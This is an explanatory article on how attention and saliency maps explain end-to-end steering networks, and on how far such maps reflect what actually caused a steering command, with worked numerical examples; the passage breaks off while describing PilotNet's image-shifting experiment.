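# Explaining end-to-end steering with attention maps and testing failures against human perceptual limits

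## What is an end-to-end steering model, and what is an attention map?

An end-to-end steering model is a neural network that maps camera images directly to a steering command. It learns what to use in the images from examples of driving, usually recordings of people at the wheel, without being programmed to find lane markings, other cars or the edge of the road. Some of these models contain an attention layer, which gives each region of the image a weight and passes the weighted regions on to the steering output. An attention map is a heat map of those weights drawn over the camera image.

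Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, name passengers, insurance companies, police and developers among the people who may need to know what triggered a car's behaviour. When a car steers badly, these people need to find out what in the image made the model steer that way, and whether a human driver given the same view would also have failed. Attention maps can help identify the cause, but comparing the model with a human driver requires measurements of what drivers can and cannot see.

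### One frame in, one steering command out

PilotNet, which the chip maker NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016, is a simple example. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a network that takes a single frame from a front-facing camera and returns one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The correct output is 0.005 for a right-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres, −0.005 for the same bend to the left, and zero for a straight road. The team used the inverse because the turning radius of a straight line is infinite. Unlike the steering wheel angle for a given bend, 1/r also does not depend on the make of car.

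The network learns by imitating human drivers, using about 72 hours of ordinary driving video that the team recorded and paired with the driver's steering. For each frame, the network computes a steering command, and the training program adjusts the network's roughly 250,000 parameters to reduce the average squared difference between its commands and the human's. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, which Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, define as supervised learning on pairs of situations and expert actions. The driver's steering is the only training signal, and no labels mark where the road is.

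Competent drivers keep to their lane, so recordings of them contain very few examples of getting back into it, and a network trained only on those recordings will slowly drift off the road. To prevent this, Bojarski and colleagues added two cameras, mounted to the left and right, and used software to warp the images to imitate a car that was off-centre or pointing the wrong way. They paired each altered image with a steering command that would bring the car back to its proper position within two seconds.

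The alternative is a modular system. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues, 2019) divides it into four components: perception and localisation, route planning, behaviour arbitration (which decides the car's next moves along the route) and motion control. Any of these may be a neural network. Unlike in an end-to-end model, an engineer can read what one component passes to the next and notice, for example, that a pedestrian is missing from the list of detected objects.

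An end-to-end model has no such list. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) defend this choice by arguing that hand-designed interfaces lose information that later stages need. They also accept the drawback that nobody can explain in fine detail how a large network reaches its output. Attention maps are an attempt to provide part of that explanation.

### From ALVINN to present-day cars

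The idea is a quarter of a century older than PilotNet. In *ALVINN* (1989), Dean Pomerleau described a small network at Carnegie Mellon University that took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image and chose one of 45 directions of travel. It drove a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads rather than having it copy a human driver.

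Pomerleau introduced imitation in the second version, which he presented in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990). The network learned in about five minutes while a person drove the van, and could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau solved the recovery problem much as NVIDIA later would, by shifting and rotating each image to make 14 more.

On one test road, a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network drove well in the direction it had trained on but swerved from side to side when driving the other way. Pomerleau traced this early failure by examining the network's internal units, which detected the road itself only weakly and relied heavily on the position of the ditch, now on the left. A human driver probably would not have failed for this reason, since most people who can drive a dirt road one way can also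 drive it back.

In 2003 the American defence research agency DARPA funded DAVE, a radio-controlled model car that learned from a person's remote steering and travelled about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. PilotNet used the same approach on public roads. Bojarski and colleagues report that it steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each human takeover lasts six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator tests, that is about one takeover every five minutes. By mid-2020 the best version averaged about 500 kilometres of highway between takeovers, and PilotNet produced a path for a separate controller to follow instead of a steering command.

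*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) observes that camera-based planners in research also now generally output waypoints, which are positions along the road ahead, and leave the steering to a simple controller. Rahmani and colleagues write that imitation learning is increasingly part of real-world deployments. The deployed cars are not necessarily end-to-end, because a company can also use imitation learning to train one component of a modular system.

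### How an attention layer weighs the image

An attention layer works on features rather than raw pixels. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, computes these features by sliding small filters across the picture. Each filter is a block of learned numbers that responds strongly wherever the pixels match its pattern, such as a sharp edge. Later layers combine these responses into more complex patterns. Because the filters slide over the image, each response corresponds to a particular location in it.

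The result is a grid of vectors. Kim and Canny's model turns an image 80 pixels high and 160 wide into a 10 by 20 grid of 200 vectors, each containing 64 numbers. Each vector corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, although the filters also use pixels around the patch.

The attention layer computes a score e for each place and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

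Here αᵢ is the attention weight of place i, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the places. The weights are positive and add up to one. For three places with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies each vector by its weight, and the remaining layers compute the steering from the products. A weight near zero almost removes its region from the input to those layers.

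To make the attention map, the software enlarges the grid of weights to the size of the image, blurs it slightly and colours it. Because the weights add up to one, the map shows each region's share of the total, not an absolute amount. The weight on a cyclist can rise only if the weight elsewhere falls. Even a frame of thick fog with nothing useful for steering will usually have a brightest spot on its map.

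Attention in a model is easily confused with human attention because they share a name. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) describes human attention as a set of mechanisms for selecting some parts of a scene and suppressing others. Researchers usually estimate it from where the eyes point, which is unreliable because drivers can look straight at something and fail to notice it. An attention weight in a model is a multiplier inside a calculation. Researchers have to measure whether the large weights fall where drivers look, because the shared name doesn't imply that they do.

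A saliency map can look just like an attention map, but it comes from a separate method applied to the network after training. PilotNet has no attention layer, so *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) computes a saliency map from the responses of the network's filters. The method averages the responses within each layer, enlarges the deepest layer's average to the size of the layer below, multiplies the two averages, and repeats this down to the camera image. Places where every layer responded strongly come out bright. In the published examples, these included lane lines, the bases of cars and, on a road without markings, the parked cars along its edge.

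Turning off the saliency calculation doesn't change how the car steers, whereas changing the attention weights changes the input to the steering layers. There is therefore more reason to treat an attention map as a description of the computation, but only a limited one, because later layers may not use a region with a large weight. Kim and Canny expected this and added a filtering step to remove regions that have no effect on the output.

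### Why a small steering error can still end in a crash

Developers test driving models in two ways. An open-loop test replays recorded driving and measures how closely the model's output matches the driver's actions. It is cheap and needs no simulator, but *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that it "never confronts the model with the consequences of its own actions". In a closed-loop test, the model drives in simulation or on a road, and each new image depends on where its earlier commands have taken the car.

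The usual open-loop score for steering is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the predicted and recorded steering angles over all frames. A model that is off by 1, 0 and 5 degrees in three frames has a mean absolute error of 2 degrees. Kim and Canny's attention models scored between about 1.2 and 4.2 degrees on unseen video, depending on the dataset. They did not test the models in closed loop. A common closed-loop score is the success rate, the share of trials in which the car completes its route.

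The first score is only a rough predictor of the second. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) trained 45 steering models and tested them both ways in CARLA, a driving simulator with towns, traffic and weather. On ordinary forward-facing video, the correlation between squared steering error and success rate had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For absolute error it was 0.61. These figures exclude the half of the models with the worst open-loop scores, which tends to weaken any correlation, but developers have to choose among the better half.

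Two of the models had similar prediction errors, and over most of the recording both strayed from the correct angle by comparable amounts. Yet one completed most of its trials while the other crashed in every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A large error that lasts a second or two in a bend hardly changes an average taken over hours of video. Small errors that are all to one side eventually take the car off the road, whereas errors of the same size that alternate between left and right make it wobble around its path.

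Aich and colleagues later tested 82 models on longer and harder routes in CARLA and found weaker correlations between open-loop scores and driving performance than the 2018 study had. One open-loop measure checks only whether the model steered in the same direction as the driver (left, right or straight). Its correlation with success rate was 0.65 in the 2018 study, while its correlation with driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions, was 0.22 in the newer one.

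They give three reasons for the gap. Recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so the average says little about emergencies. Steering error also doesn't account for consequences, since equal drifts to the left and right score the same even when there is a car in the left lane. And in a closed loop, small errors compound. The score can also understate how well a model drives. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop measures often penalise a valid manoeuvre that differs from the one the human chose.

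Developers can use open-loop error to track progress within one family of models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by the robotaxi company Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failure rates moved together in a regular way as models of one design got larger. The relationship did not hold between designs, so developers have much less reason to rely on open-loop error when comparing a model that has an attention layer with one that does not.

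The difference between the two tests also affects what an attention map can explain. Each map covers a single frame, but the car may leave its lane several seconds after the steering command that caused the error. By then the camera shows a view that no careful driver would have produced. An experimenter who wants to test whether a person would have failed in the same place therefore has to show people what the model's camera recorded rather than the view from a well-driven car.

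## How does an attention layer explain a steering command?

An attention layer explains a steering command by showing how heavily the network weighted each image region before computing the command. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim et al., 2018) calls this kind of explanation introspective because it draws on the system's internal state, and contrasts it with a rationalisation, which justifies the behaviour after the fact. How much of the steering the weights account for depends on what the network does before and after applying them, which varies considerably between designs.

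### From a camera frame to a turning radius

Kim and Canny first trained a convolutional network, with the same five layers of filters as PilotNet, to predict steering directly from the image. They then used its filters to turn each frame into the 10 by 20 grid of feature vectors, and trained an attention layer and a recurrent network on that grid. They left out pooling, a common step that shrinks the grid by keeping only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, because it discards information about where each response came from.

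The recurrent network is a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from one frame to the next. At frame t, the attention layer computes the score e of each place i from the feature vector x at that place and the hidden state h from the frame before:

eₜᵢ = f(xₜᵢ, hₜ₋₁)

The function f is a small learned layer applied identically at every place in the picture. Softmax then turns the scores into the weights αₜᵢ. Because the scores also depend on h, the same picture can produce different maps depending on what the camera recorded just before it. A map that looks odd on a single frame may therefore make sense when viewed with the preceding frames.

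The network keeps the weighted vectors in their places, as one long list:

yₜ = (αₜ₁xₜ₁, αₜ₂xₜ₂, …, αₜ₂₀₀xₜ₂₀₀)

The list has 12,800 entries, because each of the 200 places has a vector of 64 numbers. Earlier attention models, built for captioning images and recognising actions in video, averaged the weighted vectors into one, which here would leave only 64 numbers. Kim and Canny write that keeping the vectors in place made the steering significantly more accurate, though their results table doesn't include the averaged version.

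A final layer computes the inverse turning radius u from yₜ and the current hidden state. To compare the output with the recorded steering angle θ, Kim and Canny convert it:

θ = u · d · K · (1 + k·v²)

In this formula, d is the distance between the front and rear wheels, K is the ratio between the turn of the steering wheel and the turn of the road wheels, v is the speed, and k is a constant for the car's slip.

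The map leaves out some of this calculation. The final layer receives the hidden state directly, so earlier frames can change the steering without passing through the current frame's weights. The network also multiplies yₜ by a single number between 0 and 1, computed from the hidden state. When that number is close to zero, the current image has almost no influence on the command, but the map still shows weights that add up to one.

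Kim and Canny also tried to control how widely the attention spreads. They trained on clips of 20 frames and added a penalty to the steering error:

loss = Σₜ |uₜ − ûₜ| + λ Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ αₜᵢ)

The first term compares the recorded value u with the predicted value û. In the second, the inner sum is the total weight that place i receives over the clip, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As printed, the penalty has no effect, because the weights in each frame add up to one and the second sum therefore always equals 200 − 20 = 180. Kim and Canny took the idea from a captioning model that squares the bracket. Their code presumably did the same, since their published maps widen as λ rises from 0 to 10 and 20. With the square, a model that put all its weight on the same place in every frame would incur a penalty of 560, against 162 for a model that spread its weight evenly.

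### A worked example with four regions

Suppose an image has only four regions, side by side, and the filters produce one number for each, the strength of any lane edge they detect there. The attention layer gives the regions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the region's weight. The multipliers in the steering layer are invented but plausible, with an edge on the left steering the car right and an edge on the right steering it left.

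| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Attention weight | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Lane-edge feature | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weight × feature | 0.580 | 0.047 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Multiplier in the steering layer | 0.010 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| Contribution to 1/r | 0.00580 | 0.00024 | −0.00004 | −0.00026 |

The contributions add up to a curvature of about 0.0057 per metre, which is a right-hand bend with a radius of roughly 175 metres. At speeds low enough to ignore tyre slip, the driver of a car with 2.7 metres between its axles and a steering ratio of 15 would turn the steering wheel about 13 degrees.

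The attention map of this frame would have a bright patch on the far left, and that region supplies nearly all of the command. The rest of the map is less reliable because it shows the row of attention weights, while the command is the sum of the bottom row. For example, the far-right region has about a seventh of the left region's weight but contributes slightly more to the steering, because its feature is stronger and the steering layer multiplies it by a larger number.

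The example also shows why keeping the regions in place matters. If the network added the weighted features together, the steering layer would receive a single number, 0.66. Mirroring the image moves the strong edge and the high score to the far right. With the regions in place, the command becomes −0.0057, a bend to the left, but the sum is still 0.66, so the car would turn right again. Real feature vectors have many entries and can carry some information about position themselves, so adding them together loses less of that information in practice.

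### Steering error with and without attention

Kim and Canny tested the model on about 16 hours of video from three datasets, mostly highway driving in clear daylight. The table gives the mean absolute steering error, in degrees, on held-out video. The ranges in the last column cover the three settings of λ.

| Dataset | Plain network | Recurrent network without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|
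| Comma.ai (about 7 hours) | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.44–2.56 |
| HCE, a Hyundai research centre (about 1 hour) | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.18–1.25 |
| Udacity (about 8 hours) | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.15–4.19 |

Kim and Canny conclude that attention does not make steering less accurate. Their figures support this but do not show that attention improves accuracy. Results with attention range from 0.10 degrees better than the plain network to 0.07 degrees worse, while the standard deviation of the errors is between about 1.6 and 5 degrees. The only sizeable gain is over the recurrent network on the Hyundai data, which consists of one hour of highway driving.

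Changing λ visibly changed the attention maps but changed the steering error by no more than 0.12 degrees. Two models can therefore steer almost equally well but produce different maps of the input they used, and the steering error gives no reason to trust one map over the other. All the models were also several times more accurate on their training video, with errors below 0.6 degrees, so they had partly memorised it.

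### A separate map for each navigation command

*Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020) tested an attention model in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. The model receives a single frame and a navigation command: follow the lane, go straight, turn left or turn right. All four commands share the same filters, but each has its own branch with its own attention and steering layers, so the same frame can produce four attention maps. The right-turn branch tends to put its weight low in the image, along the kerb the car would follow, while the left-turn branch tends to put it higher up, where the car would have to cross the road.

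Instead of a grid of small cells, the model uses 48 fixed and overlapping boxes: two vertical halves of the image, six full-width bands, eight boxes a quarter of the image in size and 32 boxes an eighth of its size. It divides each box into 4 by 4 cells and keeps the strongest response of each of its 64 filters in each cell, which gives a vector rᵢ of 1,024 numbers. The attention layer joins all 48 vectors into one list r and computes all the scores together. It then adds up the weighted vectors:

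α = softmax(rW + b)

r̄ = Σᵢ αᵢ rᵢ

W and b are learned numbers, and the steering layers compute the angle from r̄ alone. Even the smallest box covers an eighth of the picture, so the map can indicate the side of the road but cannot single out a distant cyclist. The model controls only the steering while the car runs at constant throttle, averaging about 10 kilometres per hour, so its maps could never explain a failure to brake.

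Cultrera and colleagues trained the model on about 14 hours of driving in one simulated town and tested it on 1,200 drives, half of them in a second town. The model completed 84% of the drives with attention and 69% without it. This comparison favours attention more clearly than Kim and Canny's does, but the version without attention also processes the whole image instead of the 48 boxes, so some of the gain may come from the boxes.

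Results were weaker in the unseen town. On longer routes with traffic, in familiar weather, the attention model's success rate fell from 89% in the training town to 40% in the unseen one. Without attention, it fell from 79% to 18%. A competing model that also received depth images completed 87% of the same drives in the unseen town. Averaged over all tasks, attention added 8 percentage points in the training town and 22 in the unseen one. It seems to have helped more in unfamiliar surroundings, although it did not make the model reliable there.

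In another experiment, Cultrera and colleagues replaced the joint scoring of the boxes with a small layer that scored each box from its own contents, without information about the other boxes or its own position. In a reduced set of tests in the training town, the model still completed every straight drive, but its success rate fell from 97% to 47% on routes with one turn and from 91% to 39% on longer routes with traffic. The success rate fell because, as in the worked example, a sum discards the order of the regions. If the scores also ignore position, the network has little means of distinguishing a junction on the left from one on the right. Kim and Canny's network also scores each place separately, but it keeps the weighted vectors in order, which preserves the position information.

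Removing just the 32 small boxes lowered average success by only 2.5 points, compared with 7 points for removing just the eight medium ones. The small boxes supply most of the map's detail, so the detail that makes the map readable contributed little to the driving.

Cultrera and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to explicitly learn attention for autonomous driving. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kim and Canny's paper, which they cite and which appeared three years earlier. They describe Kim and Canny's model as weighting its features with an external source of saliency, but its attention layer learned its weights from the steering task, just as the layer in Cultrera and colleagues' model does. They are right that Kim and Canny trained their model in separate stages. Cultrera and colleagues' contribution was to train everything together, give each command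 its own attention and test the result in closed loop.

### Letting the network choose its regions

A fixed grid limits what a map can show, because the network can only weight the boxes in the grid. In *Explaining autonomous driving with visual attention and end-to-end trainable region proposals*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) let the network place the boxes itself, in two ways. A region proposal network starts from 108 preset boxes and adjusts each one using the features around it. A spatial transformer network uses the features of the whole image to compute a shift and a zoom for each of 100 windows. Steering is the only training signal in both cases.

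Movable boxes bring back the problem of giving the network each box's position. When the researchers shuffled the order of the fixed boxes before feeding them to the trained model, success on routes with one turn fell from 95% to 12%, so the network had been inferring each box's location from its place in the list. They solved this by adding two image channels containing each pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates. A model retrained with these channels completed 97% of the same routes even with the boxes shuffled. The table gives average success rates over the four driving tasks, in per cent.

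| | Training town, familiar weather | Training town, new weather | New town, familiar weather | New town, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 87.5 | 86.0 | 43.5 | 58.0 |
| Fixed grid | 93.8 | 96.0 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| Region proposal network | 89.8 | 86.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
| Spatial transformer | 96.3 | 97.0 | 72.5 | 73.5 |

Across all conditions, the spatial transformer averages about 85%, only one point more than the fixed grid, and the region proposal network does worse than both. The main reason to use movable boxes is therefore the maps they produce. The spatial transformer's maps are finer, and for turns they highlight the centre line and then the side where the junction opens. In CARLA the centre line often breaks off at junctions, and the researchers infer that the model uses the gap as a cue for turning. Maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses like this one, which a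 person could test by painting over the gap.

The 2023 model also concatenates the weighted vectors instead of adding them up as Kim and Canny did. It is impossible to say whether this improved the driving, because the success rates for the fixed grid are identical to those published in 2020 for the version that used a sum.

### Why maps come out vague, and the attentional bottleneck

Attention layers tend to highlight irrelevant regions as well as relevant ones. Kim and Canny explained in 2017 that the layer has to pass on every region that might matter, and later layers determine which ones do. The layer therefore gives weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. Weighting an irrelevant region does little harm if later layers ignore it, so Kim and Canny filtered their maps afterwards.

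Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, changed the network instead. They worked at Waymo with ChauffeurNet, a planning network that predicts where the car should go next. Its input is a set of drawings of the scene from above, rather than a camera image. The drawings cover 80 by 80 metres, with separate layers for the road map, speed limits, traffic lights, route and other road users. When Kim and Bansal added ordinary attention to the network, the attention maps were vague and the predicted paths became less accurate.

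Their remedy was to force everything that passes through the attention layer into one short vector z:

z = Σᵢ g(aᵢ, vᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the weighted feature vector at place i, vᵢ is a code made of sines and cosines that gives its position, and g is a small learned network. This is again a sum, but the position codes are included before the addition, so a mirrored scene no longer produces the same total. Because z can hold little information, the network does better if it concentrates its weight on the few things that affect the path.

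Kim and Bansal used entropy, −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ, to measure how concentrated the maps were. It is zero when one place has all the weight and largest when every place has equal weight. For the four regions in the worked example it is 0.95, and an even spread would give 1.39. The bottleneck produced maps with lower entropy than ordinary attention did, and its paths were slightly more accurate than those of ChauffeurNet without attention. The position codes made the maps even sparser but slightly reduced accuracy.

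Passing information such as the road layout through the bottleneck made either the maps or the driving worse, so Kim and Bansal sent it to the planner by a second route that bypasses the attention layer. A dark area on the map can therefore mean either that the planner did not use what was there or that the information arrived by the other route. The method also does not carry over to camera images, where, as Kim and Bansal point out, road, cars and signs share neighbouring pixels and nobody can separate them into layers beforehand. Even the sparser maps sometimes missed things that should have mattered, such as oncoming lanes at an intersection.

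### Transformer drivers and trained attention maps

In the models so far, each region has one weight, so the map can be drawn by enlarging and colouring the grid of weights. Transformers, which have since become the standard architecture, do not give each region a single weight. A transformer treats each place in the feature grid as a token, and in every layer each token becomes a mixture of information from all the tokens. For N tokens, the weights form an N × N table, where each row contains the weights that one token gives to every token. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, each with its own table.

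*Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* (2023) introduced CIL++, a driving model that uses a transformer to relate image patches from three cameras with a combined view of 180 degrees. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a configuration of CIL++ with four layers of four heads each, so it produces 16 attention tables per frame. After the last layer, the network averages all the tokens and computes steering and acceleration from the average.

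To get a map from these tables, Porres and colleagues take the last layer, average its four heads and then average the rows, which gives the average weight each token received from all the tokens. Averaging the heads can hide that the network processed two objects separately. If one head gives 0.9 of its weight to a cyclist and 0.1 to a traffic light, and another head does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each. Averaging the rows hides which tokens used the information.

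Choosing the last layer has a different drawback. By then each token has passed through three rounds of mixing, so the token for a patch of pavement may contain information about a pedestrian elsewhere in the picture, but the map still shows that token's weight over the pavement.

Porres and colleagues report that they could not get readable maps out of CIL++ even when it drove perfectly, so they trained the maps to be readable. They used the simulator to make masks that mark vehicles, pedestrians, signs, traffic lights, lane markings and road edges within 20 or 40 metres, and added a second term to the training loss:

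L_att = Σⱼ Mⱼ log(Mⱼ / Āⱼ)

M is the mask, scaled to add up to one, and Ā is the averaged attention map. The published formula also contains a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum is zero when the map matches the mask and grows as the two diverge. The masks are needed only during training, and the network itself stays the same.

The extra term improved driving more when the model had less training data. With 14 hours of data from one town, it raised the success rate in a second town from 41% to 79%, averaged over three rounds of tests. With 4 hours, it raised the rate from 16% to 65%. With 55 hours from six towns, tested on other routes, the rate rose only from 70% to 73%, which is within the variation between rounds. The 55-hour model did commit fewer infractions with the extra term, and its infraction score rose from 0.51 to 0.70, where 1 means no infractions. The masks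 seem to help mainly by making up for limited training data, since they show early on which objects tend to matter.

An explanation is faithful if it shows what determined the output, and an attention map can look reasonable without doing that. When the training loss penalises maps that don't look reasonable, a map that highlights cars and lane markings shows that the training worked, but not that the steering depended on them in that frame. The loss also applies only to the average across heads, so individual heads can still put their weight elsewhere as long as the average highlights the right things.

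### Maps from models that combine vision, language and action

Many driving models of 2025 and 2026 are vision-language-action models, which build on a language model that also accepts images. They usually output a path, often after generating a short description of the scene and the intended manoeuvre. Image patches, words and path points all become tokens in the same network, so anyone drawing an attention map has to choose which tokens' attention to show, as well as which heads and layers.

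*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) maps the model's attention for a whole path. The model writes the car's future positions over four seconds as text, and the map averages the attention weights that all of these position tokens give to each image patch. If the car ahead determines the first second of the path and a junction determines the last, both appear on the map, but it doesn't show which part of the path each one affected.

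*VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a planner that could avoid this, since it has eight separate queries, one for each half-second of the path, each with its own weights. But its attention operates on features that two large pretrained models have already computed. In one of these models, the features for each patch also depend on the route command and the car's recent motion, so a weight on a patch of road is partly a weight on information from outside that patch.

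Yang and colleagues found that a version trained mainly on text about driving scattered its attention across the scene, while their own method, which trains the image encoder to bring out traffic objects, concentrated attention on those objects. *Latent-WAM* (2026) describes the same contrast between a driving model that learned from a separate geometry model and one that did not. Yang and colleagues also measured the difference by adding up the attention inside the boxes around cars, pedestrians, signs and similar objects and dividing by the area of the boxes. The improvement on this measure is less impressive than it looks because the boxes come from the same object detector that supplied the training signal, and the 1,000 test scenes come from the training portion of the dataset.

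A model can also be trained to describe its focus in words. *FocusDrive* (2026) trains a model to first name and locate objects that people selected as important, and then plan its path. The description could be what Kim and colleagues (2018) called a rationalisation, because the network may compute the path from something other than those objects.

An attention map also depends on the stage of processing it comes from. *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025) compared two maps of the same frame in robot models. Attention covered the scene broadly while the model processed its instructions, and narrowed to a few areas when it produced the action. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) scores image patches by averaging all the heads and adding up the weight each patch receives, but it takes these weights from the image encoder, before the image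 is combined with the instruction. A map from that stage cannot depend on the instruction, so for a car it would look the same whether the command was to turn left or right.

Layers differ just as much. *VAT* (2025), another robot model, makes a separate map for each layer by averaging over heads and action tokens. With one image encoder, attention was focused in the earlier layers and dispersed in the later ones. With another, it concentrated on irrelevant background. Publishing only the most convincing layer's map would give a misleading impression of the model, and averaging the maps over all layers would not accurately describe any single layer.

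*Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026) measures how much the layers of a driving model, Alpamayo-R1, differ in their effect on its planned path. The model has 36 layers with 28 heads each, so it has 1,008 sets of weights for every token that gathers information. The researchers located the vehicle ahead in the image, added 4 to the attention scores of its patches, and compared the planned path with that of an otherwise identical run. In the worked example, the same addition would raise the far-right region's weight from 0.03 to 0.64.

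Averaged over five scenes, changing the first eight layers moved the path by 2.0 centimetres, changing the last eight moved it by 16.7, and changing all 36 moved it by 67.6. An average over all layers would give the first eight the same weight as the last eight, although they had only about an eighth of the effect on the path. The change did not reach the part of the model that writes its reasoning, so the written explanation stayed the same, word for word.

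*Look Before Acting* (2026) provides evidence against taking maps from late layers. In that study of robot models, hiding the relevant image patches did the most damage in the early layers and hardly mattered in the deepest ones. The two experiments used different models, and one amplified information while the other removed it, so both results may be right. The right layer may depend on the model.

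The larger shifts in Alpamayo-R1's path also do not show that it was responding to the vehicle itself, because Nagendra Prasad and colleagues compared the amplified runs only with unmodified runs. They say the most important missing experiment is to amplify an equally large patch of empty road or a different car.

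## Do the highlighted regions cause the steering?

The highlighted regions often do not cause the steering. When Kim and Canny masked the bright patches on their attention maps one at a time, more than half had no effect on the network's output. A large attention weight shows only that the layer passed a region's features on strongly, and later layers may not use them.

The direct way to measure a region's influence is to remove it and run the network again. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, call this leave-one-out and define the score of part i as

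LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

where f(x) is the output for the complete input x. They point out that attention weights leave out much of what a transformer computes, including the vectors that the weights multiply and the layers that process the result. In earlier experiments that they cite, language models performed surprisingly well even with fixed attention patterns in place of learned ones. Leave-one-out covers the whole calculation because it compares only inputs and outputs. Its drawback is cost, since every region requires another run of the network, whereas an attention map comes free with each command.

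### Causal filtering

Kim and Canny reduced the cost by testing only the bright patches of the attention map. Their procedure, causal filtering, works on a short run of consecutive frames:

1. The program scatters 500 random points over the maps, with more points where the weights are higher. Each point has a position in the image and a position in time.
2. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups points that lie close together and discards isolated ones as noise.
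3. For each cluster in each frame, the program draws a convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take around the points.
4. It masks the area inside the hull, runs the network again and measures how the prediction changes.
5. It keeps the patch on the map if masking it had an effect, and deletes it otherwise.

On the Comma.ai video, 62% of the patches had no effect, compared with 58% on the Hyundai (HCE) video. Kim and Canny give no figure for the Udacity video. They also do not state how large a change counts as an effect, and both percentages depend on that threshold.

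Kim and Canny describe the masking in two different ways. In the introduction, they say they set the patch's attention weights to zero, but in the method section they say they set its pixels to zero, which makes them black.

Zeroing a region's attention weights stops its features from reaching the steering layer through the attention layer in that frame. Features from neighbouring locations still get through, and the network's filters computed them partly from the same pixels. A change in the steering command therefore shows that the steering layer was using the features from that part of the map.

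Zeroing a region's pixels removes it from the picture, which changes the features there and around its edges, and therefore the attention scores. Because the attention weights sum to one, the weights everywhere else can change too. If the steering command changes, either the network depended on that part of the picture, by whatever route, or it reacted to the black shape. An investigator who wants to know whether a cyclist affected the steering needs to zero the pixels. Zeroing the weights is the better test of whether the attention map describes the network's calculation.

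### A worked example with three regions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network steers 4.0 degrees to the right where the human driver steered 3.4 degrees, an error of 0.6 degrees. The attention map has three bright patches, and the remaining weight is spread thinly over the rest of the image.

| Masked region | Attention weight | New command | Change in command | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
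| Lane line | 0.45 | 1.0° | 3.0° | 2.4° |
| Roadside tree | 0.30 | 3.9° | 0.1° | 0.5° |
| Car ahead | 0.10 | 2.8° | 1.2° | 0.6° |

If a change of at least 0.5 degrees counts as an effect, causal filtering removes the tree and keeps the lane line and the car. The tree had three times the car's attention weight but changed the steering only a twelfth as much. With a threshold of 0.05 degrees, the filter would keep all three patches.

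The last column matters because Kim and Canny are also inconsistent about whether they measure the effect on the output or the loss of accuracy. Masking the car moves the command from 0.6 degrees above the driver's to 0.6 degrees below, so the size of the error stays the same and a filter based on accuracy would discard the car. The change in the output is the better measure for explaining a command, because a region can influence the steering without improving it.

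### Shifting parts of the image in PilotNet

PilotNet's saliency map needs a test like this even more than an attention map does, because the method uses only the responses of the five convolutional layers, not the three layers that turn them into a steering command.

One sanity check for a saliency map is to replace some of the network's learned numbers with random ones and draw the map again. If the map stays the same, it does not depend on those numbers. PilotNet's map would fail this check for the last three layers, because randomising them would ruin the steering without changing the map. Only an experiment can establish that the bright places control the steering.

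Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the highlighted regions cause the steering by moving parts of the image instead of hiding them. They marked all pixels above a saliency threshold and extended the marked area by 30 pixels, because the deeper filters respond to wider areas of the image. They treated everything else as background. They then shifted the salient area, the background or the whole image sideways by various distances in 200 images, and recorded the median change in the predicted 1/r.

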